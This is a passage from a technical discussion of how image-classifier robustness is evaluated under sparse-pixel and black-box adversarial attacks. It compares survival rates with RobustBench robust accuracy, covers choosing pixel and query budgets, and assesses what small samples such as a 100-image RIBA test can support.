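$$0.6242 \times 11.8\% = 7.4\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.579 \times 66.4\% = 38.4\%.$$

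The conversion can noticeably change how models compare. The table also includes the undefended network from the same tests and a smaller budget of 40 pixels.

| Model | Clean accuracy | 40 pixels: of correct images | 40 pixels: of all images | 100 pixels: of correct images | 100 pixels: of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.15% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| $\ell_\infty$-trained | 62.42% | 24.4% | 15.2% | 11.8% | 7.4% |
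| $\ell_2$-trained | 57.9% | 79.2% | 45.9% | 66.4% | 38.4% |

With 40 pixels, the $\ell_\infty$-trained model leads the undefended one by 17.6 points among initially correct images, but by only 10 points among all images. The lead is smaller among all images partly because the undefended model classifies more of them correctly before the attack.

Each survival rate comes from 500 images, so the converted figures have sampling error too. At 100 pixels, the approximate 95% intervals are 5.6–9.1% for the $\ell_\infty$-trained model and 36.0–40.8% for the $\ell_2$-trained one.

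These intervals assume that the 500 images represent all the images the model classifies correctly. Vo and colleagues spread them evenly over 500 random classes, so a class in which the model is usually wrong counts as much as one in which it is usually right. Let $a_c$ be the clean accuracy in class c and $s_c$ the share of its correct images that survive. When all M classes have equally many test images,

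$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_c a_c s_c = \bar{a}\,\bar{s} + \operatorname{cov}(a_c, s_c).$$

The left side is the true robust accuracy under this attack. Multiplying clean accuracy by the average survival rate gives only the first term on the right. For example, if two classes have clean accuracies of 90% and 40% and survival rates of 80% and 40%, the true robust accuracy is (72% + 16%) / 2 = 44%, but the product of the averages is 65% × 60% = 39%. If images from easy classes also resist attacks better, as seems likely, 7.4% and 38.4% are somewhat too low.

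An evaluator comparing several models could get the opposite effect by keeping only the images that all of them classify correctly. Those images are probably easier than average, so multiplying their survival rate by each model's clean accuracy would give figures that are too high. Attacking a random sample of all test images, and counting the misclassified ones as model failures, avoids both problems.

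Converting a listed robust accuracy into a share of correctly classified images is safer than the reverse, because RobustBench measures clean and robust accuracy on the same images. The Gowal network has a clean accuracy of 87.35% and a robust accuracy of 58.50%, so under AutoAttack it still correctly classifies 58.50 / 87.35 = 67.0% of the images it classified correctly before the attack.

### What no conversion can repair

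RobustBench lists an $\ell_\infty$-trained ImageNet model from the software library that Vo and colleagues used. It is probably the same model as theirs, since its clean accuracy of 62.56% is within sampling error of their 62.42%. Its robust accuracy is 29.22%, about four times the converted 7.4% for the 100-pixel attack. This ratio depends on the pixel budget, so it does not show that the model is four times as robust to faint changes as to sparse ones. With 20 pixels, BruSLeAttack leaves 26.3% of all images correctly classified, and with slightly fewer pixels the two figures would be equal.

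No value of k is equivalent to an $\ell_\infty$ limit. If the two are matched by the total size of the changes, k depends on how size is measured. On CIFAR-10, shifting every value by 8/255 is about the same size as turning one black pixel white when measured by Euclidean length, but 32 pixels when measured by the sum of absolute differences. For ImageNet at 4/255, the two measures give 12 and 787 pixels. Each limit also allows changes that the other forbids, so a model can be robust under one but not the other.

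The attackers also differ: RobustBench assumes one who knows the whole model, while Vo and colleagues gave BruSLeAttack 5,000 queries and no gradients. On the Gowal network with 20 pixels, Sparse-RS leaves 7.2% of images unbroken, and adding the gradient attacks and GRS reduces this to 3.8%. The 3.8% figure is the better counterpart to a listed robust accuracy because both come from an attacker with full access.

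For an attacker with limited queries, a dense black-box attack is the better comparison. The evaluator could run Square Attack alone, with an L∞ bound of 8/255, on the same images and with the same query budget N as the sparse attack. Both attacks would then have the same access to the model and would differ only in the kind of change they make to the image.

### Choosing k and N for a benchmark

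A pixel budget is useful for comparing models only if the attack succeeds on some images and fails on others. The next table shows robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack for three CIFAR-10 models in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. PORT is the $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-18 from the previous sections, and sAT is trained on sparse changes. Each test used 1,000 images, or 2,000 for k = 20.

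| k | Gowal, $\ell_\infty$ | PORT, $\ell_2$ | sAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.3% | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 31.3% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 47.2% |
| 20 | 6.3% | 4.7% | 35.2% |
| 30 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 19.5% |

A budget of five pixels separates the models well. With 30 pixels, the attacks succeed on nearly every image for the first two models, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. An undefended network needs an even smaller budget, since its robust accuracy is 20.6% with three pixels and 0.1% with ten.

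The choice of k can also change the ranking. PORT leads the Gowal network by 15 points at k = 5 pixels but trails it by 1.6 points at k = 20. Reporting results at two or three values of k, such as 5, 10 and 20, shows this reversal, which a single value would hide.

ImageNet models also differ most at small pixel budgets. Under sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels, the four adversarially trained models in the same paper range from 11.4% to 46.1%. With 100 pixels, three of them fall between 1.3% and 4.6%, and the XCiT is at 14.7%.

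The query budget N should match the number of queries a real attacker could make or, for a worst-case estimate, be as large as computing time allows. Like k, N can hide differences between models. Under SparseEvo, the ResNet-50 and the ViT were far apart after 10,000 queries but almost level after 20,000.

A pilot run on a few hundred images can find suitable values. The evaluator tries several pixel budgets on the weakest and strongest models and keeps those that leave, say, between 10% and 90% of images unbroken on both. If no single budget does this, the benchmark needs a smaller one for the weak models and a larger one for the strong models. The pilot's success curves also show whether the attack is still breaking many images when it reaches N.

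Pilot images, like tuning images, should stay out of the final test. On CIFAR-10, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses test images 0–999 to choose settings, 1000–1999 to measure how reliable the gradients are, and 2000–3999 for the final comparison.

The evaluator should fix k and N before comparing any attacks, because different values can favour different attacks. On the Gowal network with five pixels, sparse-AutoAttack leaves 44.3% of images unbroken and the early version of GRS leaves 45.2%. With 15 pixels, the figures are 10.8% and 9.5%. A supporter of either attack could therefore pick the budget at which that attack wins. The evaluator can prevent this by writing down the budgets, images, losses and seeds in advance.

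Testing several pixel budgets is practical on small networks. Testing nine models with three pixel budgets on 1,000 images each, at N = 10,000, takes at most 270 million queries. The official Sparse-RS program took 277–423 seconds per 1,000 images on three small CIFAR-10 networks. At that speed, the 27 runs would take two to three hours on one graphics card. Larger networks would take longer.

### Listed and sparse figures for the same models

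The table compares two pairs of $\ell_\infty$-trained models to check whether a high place on the leaderboard predicts robustness to sparse changes. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard figures come from a list that Croce and colleagues published in 2022, and the sparse figures come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. The last column counts an image as broken if either sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) or GRS broke it.

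| Model | Listed clean accuracy | Listed robust accuracy | k | Sparse-RS | sAA | sAA and GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gowal | 87.35% | 58.50% | 20 | 7.2% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PORT, $\ell_\infty$ | 84.59% | 55.54% | 20 | 9.2% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 72.34% | 41.78% | 50 | 40.3% | 28.4% | 23.4% |
| ImageNet, Wong ResNet-50 | 55.62% | 26.24% | 50 | 9.3% | 7.6% | 6.1% |

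On CIFAR-10, the Gowal network is three points ahead of PORT on the leaderboard but slightly behind it under sparse attacks. PORT's sparse lead shrinks as the attacks get stronger, from 2.0 points under Sparse-RS to 1.3 under sparse-AutoAttack and 0.4 when GRS is added. On 2,000 images, 0.4 points is about eight images, which could easily be chance. These results give no good reason to call either model more robust to sparse changes at this budget.

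On ImageNet, the XCiT leads the Wong network by about 16 points on the leaderboard and 17 under the combined sparse attacks. With 1,000 images, chance cannot explain a sparse lead that large. The XCiT also classifies more clean images correctly, but this accounts for only part of the lead. Based on the listed clean accuracies, about 32% of its correct answers remain correct under the combined attacks, compared with 11% for the Wong network. The XCiT is also a transformer, while the Wong network is convolutional, so the comparison does not show that $\ell_\infty$ robustness caused the sparse robustness.

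One pair of models per dataset is too little evidence for a general rule, because two unrelated rankings would still put a pair in the same order half the time. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests five $\ell_\infty$-trained and four $\ell_2$-trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Even a perfect match between the rankings would occur by chance once in 24 times for the four $\ell_2$ models and once in 120 for the five $\ell_\infty$ models. A study would need dozens of models with similar architectures and training data.

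Pooling the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ models to get a larger sample would be a mistake, because RobustBench uses a different limit for each norm and the listed figures are not on a common scale. For example, the two Engstrom2019Robustness models for CIFAR-10 are listed at 49.25% robust accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and 69.24% under the $\ell_2$ limit. The $\ell_2$-trained models in the GRS paper also have slightly higher average accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack, at 8.7% compared with 6.7% for the $\ell_\infty$-trained models. If the listed $\ell_2$ figures are generally higher, pooling all nine models could produce a positive correlation even if listed accuracy and accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack were uncorrelated within each norm.

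### What 100 images can support

In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) tested a black-box attack called RIBA on one of the leading RobustBench models. RIBA can change every pixel by a small amount, so its results don't apply to pixel budgets, but they show how much a small test on a leaderboard model can establish.

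RIBA trains two small components, an actor and a critic, from scratch for each image. The actor is a set of normal distributions, one for each input value, from which the attack draws its next perturbation. The critic is a neural network that predicts how well a perturbation will work. After every query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times using past results, then updates the actor 120 times using the critic's predictions. These updates need no further queries.

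Krone and colleagues attacked all 9,498 test images that an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 classified correctly. RIBA and Square Attack both succeeded on every image. RIBA used a median of 50 queries and a mean of 107, compared with 67 and 147 for Square Attack. With so many images, RIBA's lower query counts on this network are unlikely to be due to chance.

The test on the robust model was much smaller. Krone and colleagues drew 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images at random and attacked an adversarially trained WideResNet-82-8 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 and up to 10,000 queries. RIBA succeeded on 18 images, as did PGD, a standard gradient attack with up to 10,000 steps. FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, succeeded on 13.

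The exact 95% interval for RIBA's success rate on the defended model is about 11% to 27%, compared with 100% on the undefended ResNet-18. This is enough to show that the defended model is much harder to attack but still vulnerable to a black-box attack.

The comparisons between attacks are weaker. Krone and colleagues conclude that RIBA outperformed FGSM and matched PGD. RIBA's lead over FGSM is five images, which gives p = 0.06 on McNemar's test if FGSM broke no image that RIBA missed, and a higher value otherwise. The tie with PGD doesn't show that the two attacks are equally strong. If they broke no images in common, the result would be consistent with a true gap of up to about 12 points in either direction.

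The test can't be used to check the model's place on the leaderboard either. The 82% survival rate under RIBA covers only images the model initially classified correctly, so it must be multiplied by the model's clean accuracy before being compared with a listed figure. The sample is also too small to separate neighbouring entries. At a robust accuracy of about 66%, 100 images drawn from the whole test set give a margin of error of about nine points, and the top 27 models on the 2022 CIFAR-10 list are within nine points of first place. Estimating RIBA's success rate to within two points would take about 1,400 images.
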